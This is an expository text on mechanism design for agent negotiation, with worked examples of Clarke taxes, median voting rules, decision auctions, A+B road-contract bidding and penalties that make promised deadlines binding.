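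Efficiency is possible in some cases where the private information is a single number. Suppose only X knows how long a traffic jam will delay a job. Without a delay, the job costs X 20 euros and Y 24, and every ten minutes of delay adds 2 euros to X's cost and 1 to Y's. X should do the job if the delay is shorter than 40 minutes. If the platform pays X 28 euros for the job, which is X's cost at 40 minutes, X makes a profit only when it should get the job, so it reports the delay honestly.

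This works because the jam affects X more than Y. If the jam affected Y more, X might be the right choice only in a long jam. But X would earn more from the job in a short jam, so any payment that attracted X in a long jam would also attract X in a short one, when Y should drive.

Large markets can reduce the loss of efficiency. In *Double auction with interdependent values*, Kojima and Yamashita (2017) designed a double auction in which each trader does best by being honest if the others are honest, whatever information the traders turn out to have. The auction never runs a deficit, and its outcome approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

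A road closure allows a simpler remedy. Jehiel and Moldovanu's result concerns payments that depend only on what agents report, but here payments can also depend on whether the street was closed, which anyone can check the next day. In the example, a false report earns X at most 3 euros, so the platform can make lying unprofitable by setting a slightly larger penalty for reporting a closure that doesn't happen. The platform must still be able to collect the penalty, for instance from a deposit X has left.

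## Agreeing on one meeting point or time

In the auctions described so far, different agents could end up with different terms. A shared term, such as the corner where one van stops for a whole street, has to be the same for everyone, so no agent can win it from the others. The rules have to turn everyone's preferences into a single choice without rewarding agents who exaggerate.

### The Clarke tax

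Clarke's pivotal mechanism, which the first section used for a parcel locker, works for any list of options. Suppose agents P, Q and R must choose between corners A and B. The table shows what each corner is worth to them in euros, and what each agent pays.

| | A | B | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| R | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 13 | 7 |

B wins by 13 to 10. Without Q, A would have won by 10 to 7, so Q pays the difference of 3 euros. Without R, A would have won by 10 to 6, so R pays 4. P doesn't change the result and pays nothing. Economists call these payments the Clarke tax.

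As with the locker, no agent can gain by lying. If Q reported 100 for B, it would still pay 3. If P reported 14 for A, A would win, but P would pay 13 euros for something worth 10.

The tax must leave the group, because otherwise an agent could gain by misreporting its values. If the three agents shared the tax equally, each would get back 2.33 euros. If P then reported 12 for A instead of 10, B would still win, but Q would pay 5 euros and R would pay 6, and P's share would rise to 3.67 euros.

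This makes the tax expensive for a small group. P, Q and R choose the better corner but keep only 6 of its 13 euros, when they would have kept 10 by going to A without a vote. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991), who proposed the tax to help software agents reach a consensus, expect the total tax to shrink as groups grow, because a single agent is then less likely to change the result. They also suggest splitting the agents into separate voting groups and having each taxed agent pay somebody in another group. For example, the tax from one street could go to the next.

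How agents split the cost of carrying out the decision can also affect the values they report. If parking at B costs 6 euros and the neighbours split the bill according to their reported values, Q and R have a reason to understate theirs. Ephrati and Rosenschein conclude that each agent's share of the work must be fixed in advance.

Collusion is a more serious problem. If Q and R both report 100 for B, neither pays anything, because B would win without either one of them. Here they only avoid the tax, but the same trick can make B win when it is worth only 3 and 4 euros to them and A should win. Neither gains by breaking the agreement, since Q gets B for free whether it reports 3 or 100. But Q has to trust R, because if R reported its true value of 4, Q would pay 6 euros for a corner worth 3. An agent that can register twice avoids that risk. Ephrati and Rosenschein left coalitions to future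 work, so a designer who uses the tax should at least verify who the voters are.

### A meeting scheduler that uses points

Colleagues are unlikely to pay each other for convenient meeting times. *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System* (Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1994) therefore replaces money with convenience points, which the system hands out and users cannot trade. Each user rates the possible times, the time with the highest total wins, and the system deducts the Clarke tax from the users' balances. The table shows one of the paper's examples.

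| | Morning | Midday | Evening | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| User 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| User 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

User 3 likes mornings best and could force a morning meeting by giving midday no points. Evening would then have won without user 3, so the tax would rise to 5 points. That would leave user 3 with 7 − 5 = 2 points of benefit, compared with 4 − 1 = 3 for an honest rating.

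Users can rate each time at up to their full balance, even if their ratings add up to more than that balance. A limit on the sum would let a losing option affect which of the others wins. Suppose one user gives the morning 80 points and another gives the evening 69. A third user has 20 points and finds midday and evening equally good. Under a limit on the sum, this user gives 10 points to each, and the morning wins by 80 to 79. Without midday on the list, all 20 points would go to the evening, which would win with 89.

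Everyone receives the same number of new points at regular intervals, because users would again have a reason to lie if the number depended on the decisions. Users who often give way save their points and have more influence later. In the example, user 1 keeps all 5 points, while user 2 drops from 4 to 1.

The proof that honesty is best assumes that losing a point to tax is as bad for a user as losing a point of convenience. But points are useful only in later votes, so an employee who is leaving next week can spend them freely. Users may also gain from reducing a colleague's balance. If user 1 had 7 points and gave them all to the evening, midday would still win, but user 3 would lose 3 points to tax instead of 1 and so would have less influence over the next meeting. The guarantee for a single decision therefore doesn't fully carry over to a series.

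Ephrati and colleagues describe three versions of the system. In the simplest, users rate the slots in their calendars once, and the system books each meeting as the request arrives. This can waste good slots. Suppose only two slots are left. The earlier one is worth 11, 0 and 33 points to three users, and the later one is worth nothing to any of them. If the first two users ask for a meeting, they get the earlier slot, which scores 11. If all three then ask for a meeting, they get the later slot, which scores 0. Had the requests arrived in the reverse order, the total would have been 44 instead of 11. In another version, users rate the times for each meeting separately, so they can consider who will be there. In the most thorough version, they rate whole timetables, but the number of timetables grows factorially with the number of meetings.

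All three versions are for closed systems such as companies, where people have to attend and the system has access to their calendars. Without that access, a user could pretend to be busy at any slightly inconvenient time. Ephrati and colleagues also offer a more private variant, in which the system issues a signed receipt for every meeting it books. Users list their own free slots, and the system considers every slot that anyone lists unless a user has a receipt for a meeting at that time. Hiding a free slot achieves nothing if the others list theirs honestly, so honesty about free time is a Nash equilibrium. This is a weaker guarantee than a dominant strategy.

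The system can choose a place along with the time. The administrator gives points to rooms and equipment, such as extra points for a large room when many people are coming. The system adds these points to the users' ratings but does not tax the rooms.

### Choosing a point on a line without payments

A group choosing a time of day or a stop along a road may not need payments. Suppose three agents live at kilometres 0, 2 and 10 of a road, and each reports where it would like a van to stop. If the van stops at the mean of the reports, honest reports put the stop at kilometre 4. But the agent at kilometre 10 can move the stop to its home by reporting 28 instead.

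Under the median, the van stops at kilometre 2. The agent at 10 gets the same stop with any report above 2, and a report below 2 would only move the stop further away from it. Similarly, the agent at 0 can't bring the stop closer, since any report below 2 leaves it unchanged and a report above 2 moves it further away. The agent at 2 already has its preferred stop.

This argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning each agent has one favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it in either direction. Someone who can meet before or after work but not in between doesn't have such preferences.

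The median also resists groups of liars better than the Clarke tax does. To move the stop towards kilometre 10, someone who lives at or below kilometre 2 would have to lie, and would then have a longer walk. A group can therefore benefit all its members only if some of them pay the others. False identities still work, since the agent at 10 could register twice more, which would change the reports to 0, 2, 10, 10 and 10 and move the median to 10.

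The median minimises the total distance, which is 10 kilometres here, compared with 12 for the mean. But it doesn't account for how much each agent minds the distance. If each kilometre costs 5 euros for the agent at kilometre 10 and 1 euro for the others, a stop at kilometre 2 costs them 42 euros in total, compared with 18 for a stop at kilometre 10. A Clarke tax would lead to the better stop, but it would take 16 euros from the agent at kilometre 10.

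Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask agents only for their favourite points, treat all agents alike and never choose a point if another would be better for some agents and worse for none. He proved that, with n agents, every such rule that nobody can manipulate takes the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed points, which economists call phantom voters. The designer can choose only where to put the phantom voters.

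For three agents, the designer places two phantoms. If one is at each end of the road, they cancel out and the van stops at the median report. If both are at the start of the road, the van stops at the lowest report. Suppose a courier company puts both at its depot at kilometre 5 and the agents report 0, 2 and 10. The van then stops at 5, the median of 0, 2, 5, 5 and 10. It stops away from the depot only if all three agents report places on the same side of it, and then it stops at the nearest of those places. The designer can favour certain places this way, but must fix the phantoms before anyone reports.

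A few more rules become possible if agents care only about distance, so that a kilometre too far east is as bad as a kilometre too far west. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011) prove in *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness* that the outcome may then jump at certain points. For example, if a bridge makes it impossible to stop between kilometres 1 and 4, the van can go to whichever end is nearer to the median. If the median agent is at kilometre 2, the van stops at 1, and the agent has no reason to misreport its position. But if that agent disliked walking west more than walking east, it might report 3 to get a stop at 4.

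### Medians on a map

On a map, a designer can take the median east–west position and the median north–south position separately. Suppose three households live 3 kilometres west, 3 kilometres east and 3 kilometres north of a crossroads. Both medians fall at the crossroads, so the van stops there and the households travel 9 kilometres in total. Stopping 1.73 kilometres further north would give the shortest possible total, 8.20 kilometres.

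A rule that always chose this best point could be manipulated. The eastern household could bring the stop about 50 metres closer to its real home by claiming to live about 1.6 kilometres further south-east. It would need to know where the others live, and the gain is tiny. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) cites a result that this rule is approximately safe from manipulation in large groups.

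The same paper cites Meir's proof that in d dimensions, coordinate-by-coordinate medians never make the total distance more than √d times the minimum. On a map, the total is therefore at most 41% above the minimum. The paper also shows that, for a range of ways of adding up distances, these medians do very nearly as well in the worst case as any non-manipulable rule without randomness can. If people have to walk along a grid of streets, the medians along the two street directions minimise the total distance.

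The choice of axes can affect who benefits. If the designer in the example measures positions along the diagonals instead, the medians place the meeting point at the northern household's door. The total distance falls to 8.49 kilometres, but the other two households travel further than before. The axes therefore need to be fixed in advance as well.

### When time and place interact

Deciding the time and place separately works less well when the best place depends on the time. Suppose P, Q and R can meet early or late, at the station or in the square. P has a car. Q and R take the bus, and no bus leaves the station late in the evening.

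| | Early, station | Early, square | Late, station | Late, square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Q | 7 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| R | 10 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 21 | 16 | 6 | 22 |

If each agent votes for its favourite time and its favourite place, P and Q choose late, and P and R choose the station. They end up with a late meeting at the station, which is the worst of the four options and leaves Q and R stranded. Voting honestly is also no longer always an agent's best strategy, because Q gets 7 euros of value instead of nothing if it votes for an early meeting.

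*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules for setting several terms at once that no agent can manipulate, but only for separable preferences, where an agent's favourite level of one term doesn't depend on the others. Separability is a weaker requirement than the additive scores discussed earlier. P's preferences are separable, but Q's and R's are not.

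The agents could vote on complete combinations instead, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then applies, so they need payments to keep anyone from misreporting their preferences. With a Clarke tax on the combinations, the three agents meet late in the square, and only Q pays a tax, of 2 euros.

### Decision auctions

Two people can also settle a shared decision by having one buy out the other. Messy Matters' *Living the Robot-Mediated Life* describes a couple who have done this for years and call it "yootling". Both submit a sealed bid, and the higher bidder gets their way and pays the other an amount set by the lower bid. When one partner had forgotten her keys, the couple held an auction on whether the other should bring them to her. She bid 8 dollars and he bid 45, so he stayed where he was, at a price of 8 dollars. To avoid many small payments, a program charges the winner ten times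 the price with 10% probability and nothing otherwise, and that time he owed her 80 dollars.

In that auction, each partner bid what they would pay for the other's half of the decision. The rule is easier to compare with other auctions if each partner bids for the whole decision and the winner pays half the lower bid. Suppose two neighbours each want the van to stop at their own corner. One values this at 100 euros and the other at 40.

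| Low-value neighbour's bid | Who decides | Payment | Low-value neighbour's gain | High-value neighbour's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (honest) | High-value neighbour | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 90 | High-value neighbour | 45 | 45 | 55 |
| 110 | Low-value neighbour | 50 | −10 | 50 |

The neighbour with the lower value can more than double its gain by bidding 90. But if it bids 110, it wins and has to pay 50 euros for something worth 40 to it. Unlike in an ordinary second-price auction, the loser's bid affects what the loser receives, so bidding honestly is not a dominant strategy.

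The couple reply that this rarely matters in practice. Their values are usually either close together or very different, but they are never sure enough of the difference to inflate a bid by much. The partner who cares more can also punish exaggeration by bidding less and leaving the other to win at a high price. Messy Matters reports that, as far as they can tell, the "blatantly wrong person" has never won. But they are one couple who enjoy game theory and trust each other. Software agents that meet hundreds of times and remember every bid could become much better at guessing each other's values.

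With honest bids, the neighbour with the lower value gets 20 euros, the same as it could expect from a coin toss, and the other neighbour gets all the benefit of holding an auction. The couple chose this uneven split after trying alternatives. Someone desperate to win can show it with a very high bid without raising the price. The couple also accept that the richer partner will win more often, and for anyone who finds this unfair, they suggest a lump-sum payment.

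Payments between partners mean little if they share a bank account. The economist Steven Landsburg proposed that such couples pay the amount of the losing bid to another couple. If the bids are for the whole decision, this is the Clarke tax for two agents. The loser then receives nothing, which makes honesty a dominant strategy but leaves the loser uncompensated.

### Why equal shares help

Exaggeration doesn't necessarily lead to the wrong decision. Suppose each neighbour knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 120 euros. A formula in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, by Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, then gives the equilibrium bid for a value v:

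v + (120 − v)/3.

The neighbour with a value of 40 bids 66.67 euros, and the one with a value of 100 bids 106.67. Both exaggerate, which raises the payment from 20 to 33.33 euros, but they follow the same formula, so the neighbour who cares more still wins. This depends on both neighbours expecting the same range of values from each other. If everyone knows that one usually cares more, their formulas will differ and the neighbour with the lower value may win.

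Cramton and colleagues prove that a partnership with equal shares can always find an efficient solution that is voluntary and needs no outside money, if the partners' values are independent and come from the same distribution. This is impossible when one agent owns everything, as in the theorem on trade between a buyer and a seller. But partners with equal shares, like the owners of the parcel locker in the previous section, might either buy or sell. The partner who gains least from taking part expects, on average, to do neither. It therefore has no reason to overstate or understate its value, so the mechanism doesn't have to pay it to be honest.

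The shares need not be equal. With two partners and evenly spread values, the simple auction works as long as neither owns more than 57.7%. A more complicated one, in which losing bidders may also pay and large owners receive compensation beforehand, works up to 79%. The gap widens with more partners. Among twenty, the simple auction fails if anybody owns more than 5.54%, barely above an equal share, while the complicated one can work even when one partner owns 82%. However, its compensation payments depend on how likely each value is, which a designer may not know. *Dissolving multi-partnerships efficiently* (Yenmez, 2012) extends the theory to partners who jointly own several different goods and each want one of them, as when neighbours share a set of delivery slots, and shows that equal shares work there too.

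A common alternative is for one partner to name a price and let the other choose whether to buy or sell. This is less efficient because the partner who cares less about the decision can end up making it. For example, if values range from 0 to 120, a neighbour with a value of 100 does best to name a price of 80 for the whole decision. If the other neighbour's value is 90, the other buys the first one's half for 40 euros.

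Buy-outs suit decisions in which each side simply wants its own way. They can miss a compromise, such as a third corner that both neighbours would find almost as good as their own. The two sides must also agree that they own the decision jointly. The couple accept only one objection to an auction, which is that the matter isn't a 50/50 decision, and strangers could easily disagree about whether it is.

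### Many linked terms

Agents that plan something together may have to agree on a dozen terms that all affect one another. With ten terms and ten levels each, there are ten billion possible agreements, far too many to rate one by one. Ito, Hattori and Klein (2007), in *Multi-issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents*, designed a protocol in which each agent reports only the parts of this space that it likes best. It has four steps:

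1. Each agent samples possible agreements at random.
2. It improves each sample by local search, changing the terms a little at a time and mostly keeping changes that raise its value. Occasionally it accepts a worse agreement, so that it doesn't get stuck on a minor peak.
3. It turns each good agreement into a bid. The bid covers the whole region around the agreement where the agent's value is the same, and states that value.
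4. A mediator looks for a set of overlapping regions, one from each agent, with the highest total value.

The next table shows how this might work for two agents, P and Q, who are choosing a time and a point on a road.

| Bid | Time | Kilometres | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, first bid | 16:00–18:00 | 0–4 | 50 |
| P, second bid | 18:00–20:00 | 3–8 | 30 |
| Q, first bid | 17:00–19:00 | 5–9 | 45 |
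| Q, second bid | 16:30–17:30 | 2–5 | 35 |

The two first bids overlap in time but not in place. P's second bid overlaps with Q's first, for a total of 75. P's first bid overlaps with Q's second, for a higher total of 85, so the agents meet between 16:30 and 17:30, somewhere from kilometre 2 to 4. Regions are useful because two agents who each named a single favourite would almost never name the same time and place.

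In experiments by Ito and colleagues, the protocol did substantially better than existing methods when there were many interacting terms. Its main weakness is the number of bid combinations the mediator has to check. If each of three agents submits 100 bids, there are a million. With ten agents, a mediator that can check only a million combinations has to limit each agent to three bids. Fewer bids are less likely to overlap, and negotiations among five or more agents often ended without a deal. Hattori, Klein and Ito (2007) developed a follow-up in which the agents and the mediator narrow down the possible agreements in several phases. It can handle up to ten agents.

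Adding more terms causes a different problem, because each agent's local search covers a smaller share of the possibilities. Fujita, Ito and Klein (2010), in *Scalable Negotiation Protocol based on Issue-Grouping for Highly Nonlinear Situation*, note that most earlier work dealt with fewer than ten terms. Their protocol aims to handle nearly 50 by splitting them into groups. Each agent counts how often each pair of terms jointly affects its value, then proposes groups of closely linked terms. The mediator merges proposals that overlap. For example, if one agent groups terms 1 and 2 and another groups 1, 2 and 6, the mediator groups all three.

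The agents then settle each group separately by voting on small random changes. Each agent accepts (2), weakly accepts (1), weakly rejects (−1) or rejects (−2) a change, and the mediator uses the totals to guide its search. Agents therefore don't have to reveal their values.

Across 100 negotiations per setting, this protocol achieved a larger share of the best known total value than the same kind of search without groups, though the share fell as the number of terms grew. The comparison somewhat favours grouping, because the grouped version ran 500 search steps in each group and the other version ran 500 in total. With 20 agents, the merged groups left out fewer links between terms than with 3 agents, but they were larger and therefore harder to search.

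These protocols find good agreements if the agents are honest, but the protocols alone don't give agents a reason to be honest. In the example with two agents, Q can claim that its first bid is worth 60 instead of 45. The total reported value of a later meeting further along the road then rises to 90, and Q gets a true value of 45 instead of 35. A Clarke tax would prevent this by charging Q the 20 euros of value that P loses, which would leave Q with only 25. But as with bundles of parcels, the tax removes the incentive to lie only if the mediator finds the best combination of the reported bids, which soon becomes impractical as the number of agents grows.

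## Making promised deadlines and places binding

A buyer that gives points for delivery by 18:00 is ranking promises before it knows which ones will be kept. A courier that loses nothing by being late will promise whatever scores best. The theory of scoring auctions usually assumes that the winner keeps its word. In Nishimura's model, for example, the winning offer becomes a binding contract. The best evidence on how to prevent empty promises comes from American road building, where state agencies have auctioned deadlines since the 1990s.

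### A price for every day of roadworks

Roadworks delay drivers, but a contractor that competes on price alone has no reason to take those delays into account. Bajari and Lewis (2009), in *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, give the example of US 101, which carries over 175,000 commuters a day through Silicon Valley. A delay of 30 minutes each way would waste 175,000 hours of their time a day, worth 1.75 million dollars at 10 dollars an hour. California's standard highway contracts set generous deadlines and charge contractors at most 40,000 dollars for each day they are late.

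In "A+B" bidding, each contractor names a price, A, and a number of working days. The agency multiplies the days by a daily road-user cost to get B, and the bid with the lowest total of A and B wins. *Project Delivery Directive Number PD-01*, issued by California's transportation department (Caltrans), calls the method "Cost + Time Bidding".

Suppose the road-user cost is 10,000 dollars a day. A contractor that asks for 5.3 million dollars and promises 60 days scores 5.9 million. It beats a rival that asks for 5.0 million and promises 100 days, which scores 6.0 million. The agency pays the winner 5.3 million, because it uses B only to rank the bids.

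### When an honest deadline pays

Suppose a contractor will need 80 days. If it promises 60, its score improves by 200,000 dollars, so it can raise its price by that amount without lowering its chance of winning. If it promises 100, it has to cut its price by 200,000 dollars to keep the same score. The table shows, in dollars, what it gains or loses by misstating the date.

| Promise | Change in price | Daily rate | Total penalty or bonus | Net gain |
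|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | +200,000 | Penalty of 4,000 | −80,000 | **+120,000** |
| 60 days | +200,000 | Penalty of 10,000 | −200,000 | 0 |
| 60 days | +200,000 | Penalty of 14,000 | −280,000 | −80,000 |
| 100 days | −200,000 | No bonus | 0 | −200,000 |
| 100 days | −200,000 | Bonus of 6,000 | +120,000 | −80,000 |
| 100 days | −200,000 | Bonus of 12,000 | +240,000 | **+40,000** |

Let u be the road-user cost in the score, p the daily penalty for finishing late and r the daily bonus for finishing early. Each day too few in the promise earns the contractor u − p, and each day too many earns it r − u. Neither kind of lie pays if

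r ≤ u ≤ p.

When the penalty is lower than the road-user cost, contractors gain from each extra day they cut from their promised time, even if they can't meet it, so they should promise the shortest time the rules allow. Bajari and Lewis report that Caltrans, California's transportation department, set the penalty too low in some of its first A+B contracts, and contractors promised to finish in a single day.

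The agency then learns nothing from the promises, and it may also hire the wrong contractor. Suppose both contractors in the first example promise one day and add the penalties they expect, at 4,000 dollars a day, to their prices. The fast one asks for 5.536 million dollars and the slow one for 5.396 million. The slow one wins, although it costs the agency and drivers 100,000 dollars more in total. The winner will also speed up the work only if saving a day costs less than 4,000 dollars, even though each day saved is worth 10,000 dollars to drivers.

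If the penalty equals the road-user cost, contractors gain nothing by promising too few days, and if it is slightly higher, they lose by doing so. A bonus gives a contractor that is ahead of schedule a reason to keep up the pace, but a bonus above the road-user cost also gives contractors a reason to promise more days than they need. After its early experience, Caltrans set the penalty equal to the road-user cost and the bonus below it.

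The same condition applies to parcels. Suppose the buyer accepts deliveries only to the depot, and only couriers X and Z take part in a second-score auction. A fast delivery still adds 12 euros to the score. Speed adds 6 euros to X's costs and 15 euros to Z's, so only X should offer it. In the next table, each courier chooses the promise and delivery that suit it best.

| Penalty for missing 18:00 | X's best score | Z's best score | Winner | Buyer keeps |
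|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 (false promise) | 33 (false promise) | Z, late | 20 |
| 8 | 26 (true promise) | 29 (false promise) | Z, late | 22 |
| 12 | 26 (true promise) | 25 | X, on time | 25 |

At a penalty of 8 euros, X would keep its promise, but it loses the auction to a courier that plans to break its own. A penalty high enough to make the best supplier deliver on time may therefore be too low to stop rivals from winning with promises they don't intend to keep. The buyer should likewise make promises about places binding, by deducting at least 8 euros from the payment to a courier that promises delivery to the door but leaves the parcel at the depot.

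### What deadline auctions achieved in California

Bajari and Lewis collected data on more than 1,300 contracts that Caltrans awarded between 2003 and 2008. They focused on five districts that used A+B regularly, with 79 A+B contracts and 603 standard ones. Simply comparing the two groups would be misleading, because the A+B projects were about four times as large on average and were on busier roads.

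Bajari and Lewis instead used officials' rules for choosing A+B bidding. Most districts considered A+B for projects above $5 million that cost drivers more than $5,000 a day, while the San Francisco Bay Area used it for projects of more than 100 days. Bajari and Lewis compared A+B contracts with standard contracts large enough to qualify for A+B. They adjusted for size, traffic, lane closures, type of work, year and district, and separately matched each A+B contract with the most similar standard one.

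On average, the winners of A+B contracts promised to finish in 59.5% of the time the state's engineers had allowed. Bajari and Lewis value the time this saved drivers at 6.46 million dollars per contract. The winning bids were higher than for comparable standard contracts, by 1.2 to 1.8 million dollars in the regressions and 1.6 to 2.1 million in the matching. The published version, *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011), concludes that A+B contracts finished 30% to 40% faster and that drivers gained more than the state paid.

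That conclusion doesn't depend on a precise value for drivers' time. Bajari and Lewis assume that roadworks slow traffic from 55 to 35 miles per hour over at most five miles, which delays each driver by about three minutes. This seemingly cautious assumption produces daily costs about three times as high as those Caltrans used. But even a third of the estimated gain would be 2.15 million dollars, about equal to the highest estimate of the extra cost.

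The faster work does not seem to have been of lower quality. Caltrans deducts money for lateness and for failing to meet specifications, and the researchers found that these deductions were not significantly higher for A+B contracts after allowing for other differences. Deductions reflect only the faults that inspectors notice, but inspectors have the same job under both kinds of contract.

Working faster cost an estimated $474,000 per contract, but the winning bids rose by about three times that amount. Bajari and Lewis suggest two reasons. Contractors that are good at working fast also tend to have low costs in general, so rewarding speed strengthens bidders that already had an advantage. Contractors may also charge for the risk of penalties.

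Lewis and Bajari estimate that using an efficient A+B design for all the contracts would produce a gain of $1.14 billion, nearly 22% of their total value. This figure comes from a model of how contractors would bid on projects where Caltrans had never used the method, so it is less certain than the comparison of actual contracts.

The working paper, whose totals differ somewhat, also simulates cheaper policies. A daily charge of a tenth of the estimated cost to drivers achieved about four fifths of the gain from the full charge and cut the cost of speeding up the work by almost 90%. This is because the first few days are cheap to save, for instance by cutting spare time from the schedule, but the cost of each further day rises steeply. If a contractor saves twice as many days, the last one costs roughly eight times as much. Small incentives on every project therefore did better than the existing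 policy of large incentives on a few. Even shortening all standard deadlines by 10% did better than that policy.

### When things go wrong after the bid

Bajari and Lewis assume in their model that contractors know when they will finish, and the contractors in their data almost always finished on time. But in *Uncertainty in Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, Gao, Zhang and Zhao examined 223 A+B contracts from 2003 to 2018 and found that more than two thirds finished early or late. The average contract took 267 working days instead of the promised 231.

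A contractor that can't be sure how long the work will take has to choose which risk to run. Shortening the promise by one day raises its price by u. If it finishes late, the shorter promise also costs it another p in penalties, and if it finishes early, it loses r in bonus. Suppose it can't influence how long the work takes. It then does best to choose a date that it will miss with probability

(u − r)/(p − r).

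With a road-user cost of 10,000 dollars, a bonus of 6,000 and a penalty of 14,000, a contractor should promise a date that it has an even chance of meeting. If the penalty is only 10,000, the formula gives a 100% chance of being late, so the contractor should promise the earliest possible date. A penalty equal to the road-user cost is therefore enough to make contractors promise honestly when they know their finishing date, but not when they are unsure of it and the bonus is lower than the road-user cost. In the data used by Gao and colleagues, the averages were a road-user cost of about 12,000 dollars, a bonus of 7,200 and a penalty of 13,600. With these figures, a contractor should accept a 75% chance of being late. This may help explain the delays, although real contractors can also speed up or slow down.

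Unequal penalty and bonus rates also distort decisions during construction. Suppose each day is worth 10,000 dollars to drivers, the penalty for each day late is 14,000 and the bonus for each day early is 6,000. A contractor that is behind schedule will pay 12,000 dollars to save a day, which is more than the day is worth to drivers. One that is on schedule will refuse to pay 8,000 to finish a day early, although the day is worth more than that to drivers.

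If the bonus and penalty both equal the road-user cost, finishing a day sooner is worth the same to the contractor before and after the promised date. The date then no longer affects its profit, and the contract works like "lane rental", in which the contractor pays a fixed fee for every day it occupies the road. Gao and colleagues estimate that an efficient lane-rental fee would reduce the combined cost of construction and delays by 43%, or 41 million dollars per contract. That fee equals the full cost to drivers, which averaged 52,000 dollars a day, over four times the road-user cost in the actual contracts. So much of the gain probably comes from the higher charge, which Caltrans could also have used in A+B contracts.

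*Contractors' and agency decisions and policy implications in A+B bidding*, a 2015 study of the incentives in these contracts, also recommends equal rates and advises agencies not to cap the bonus. It adds that an agency may have good reason to set the road-user cost below the true cost of disruption. Equal rates suit a buyer that loses the same amount for every day or hour of delay. They are less suitable for someone hosting a party at 18:00, because the host needs to know beforehand whether the parcel will arrive in time.

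### Paying for results

Sometimes a supplier does its best and still fails. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) studies suppliers that privately know both their costs and their chances of success. If the buyer asks for these chances and believes the answers, every supplier will claim to be certain of success. The ordinary VCG payment doesn't prevent this, because it uses the reported chances to calculate how much value the supplier adds.

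Porter and colleagues make the payment depend on the result instead. In their example, completing a task is worth 210 to the buyer.

| Supplier | Cost | Chance of success | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 90% | **129** |

Supplier 3 gets the task. If it succeeds, it receives 210 − 110 = 100, the buyer's value minus the surplus that would have been available without it. If it fails, it pays 110. On average, it earns 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 110 − 60 = 19, which is what it adds to the expected surplus.

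Honesty is best for the same reason as in a second-score auction. Let q be a supplier's true chance of success, c its cost, V the buyer's value and m the best expected surplus among its rivals. If it gets the task, it expects to earn

qV − c − m.

A supplier's report can change whether it gets the task, but not this amount. If supplier 1 claimed a 100% chance of success, it would win the task but lose 54 on average. A supplier that wins the task also has good reason to try. Supplier 3 would save 60 by doing nothing, but it would give up an expected 189.

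For deadlines, the same principle means that a late courier should lose exactly what the delay costs the buyer. Suppose X plans to reach the depot by 18:00, but one time in ten it fails and arrives the next day, which costs the buyer 12 euros. Its expected surplus falls from 26 to 24.80 euros, so Z, with 25, should get the job. A penalty of 12 euros adds 1.20 to X's expected cost and lowers its best score to 24.80, so Z wins. If X fails only one time in twenty, its expected surplus is 25.40 and it should win. But when honest suppliers can fail, a penalty can also be too high. At 30 euros, X would have to add 1.50 to its price and would lose to Z.

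The main drawback is that suppliers may have to pay large sums because of bad luck. Porter and colleagues' approach could avoid this by paying every supplier an extra amount in advance, but that would make the buyer's costs unacceptably high. Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings, in *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation*, prove that the approach works only if agents are risk-neutral. A small courier that can't afford a run of bad luck doesn't meet this condition.

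Jobs that depend on each other cause further problems. Suppose a machine needs two parts, which are worth 30 euros together and nothing separately. Each part can be brought by only one courier, a different one for each part, and each courier's cost is either 0 or 20 euros. If one courier has a cost of 20 and the other a cost of 0, the job is worth doing, so the first must receive at least 20 euros. If both have a cost of 0, either could claim a cost of 20, so each must receive at least 20 euros to have no reason to lie. The buyer then pays at least 40 euros for something worth 30. Porter and colleagues use this argument to show that no mechanism can always be efficient while also making honesty a dominant strategy and protecting both the suppliers and the buyer from expected losses.

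If one courier takes over the parcel from another, the second courier's costs also depend on whether the first turns up. Honesty can still be an equilibrium in this case. If the buyer can check costs afterwards, it can reimburse the couriers and pay them a small bonus linked to the overall result. This avoids the large losses and leaves the buyer with almost all the surplus.

All these payments assume that suppliers know their own chances. In *Mechanism design with uncertain inputs (to err is human to forgive divine)*, Feige and Tennenholtz consider owners who are unsure how long their jobs will take, when all the jobs share one machine and one deadline. Even a little of this uncertainty prevents any mechanism from guaranteeing a fixed share of the possible welfare.

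### Terms that nobody can check

A payment can depend on a result only if someone can verify the result. In *Multi-Attribute Auctions with Different Types of Attributes*, Pla, López and colleagues (2014) sort the information in an auction by who provides it and whether the buyer can check it. A bidder's delivery time is verifiable because the buyer can check it on arrival, but the lowest price a bidder could accept is not, because only the bidder knows its costs. The buyer can also add information of its own, such as how often a bidder has withdrawn or delivered less than it promised.

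Pla and colleagues assume that each auction has only one unverifiable attribute, which serves as its currency. A second-price rule can keep bidders honest about that attribute, and checks after delivery can do the same for the rest. Their auction combines the rule with the checks, and they tested it in a simulated manufacturing business.

In a second-score auction, the buyer can make promised terms binding by calculating the payment from what the winner actually delivers. Suppose Z falsely offers a fast delivery to the depot for 15 euros, which scores 37, and X comes second with 26. If Z delivers tomorrow, the buyer pays the value of a slow delivery minus X's score, or 40 − 26 = 14 euros. Z's cost is 15 euros, so it loses 1 euro.

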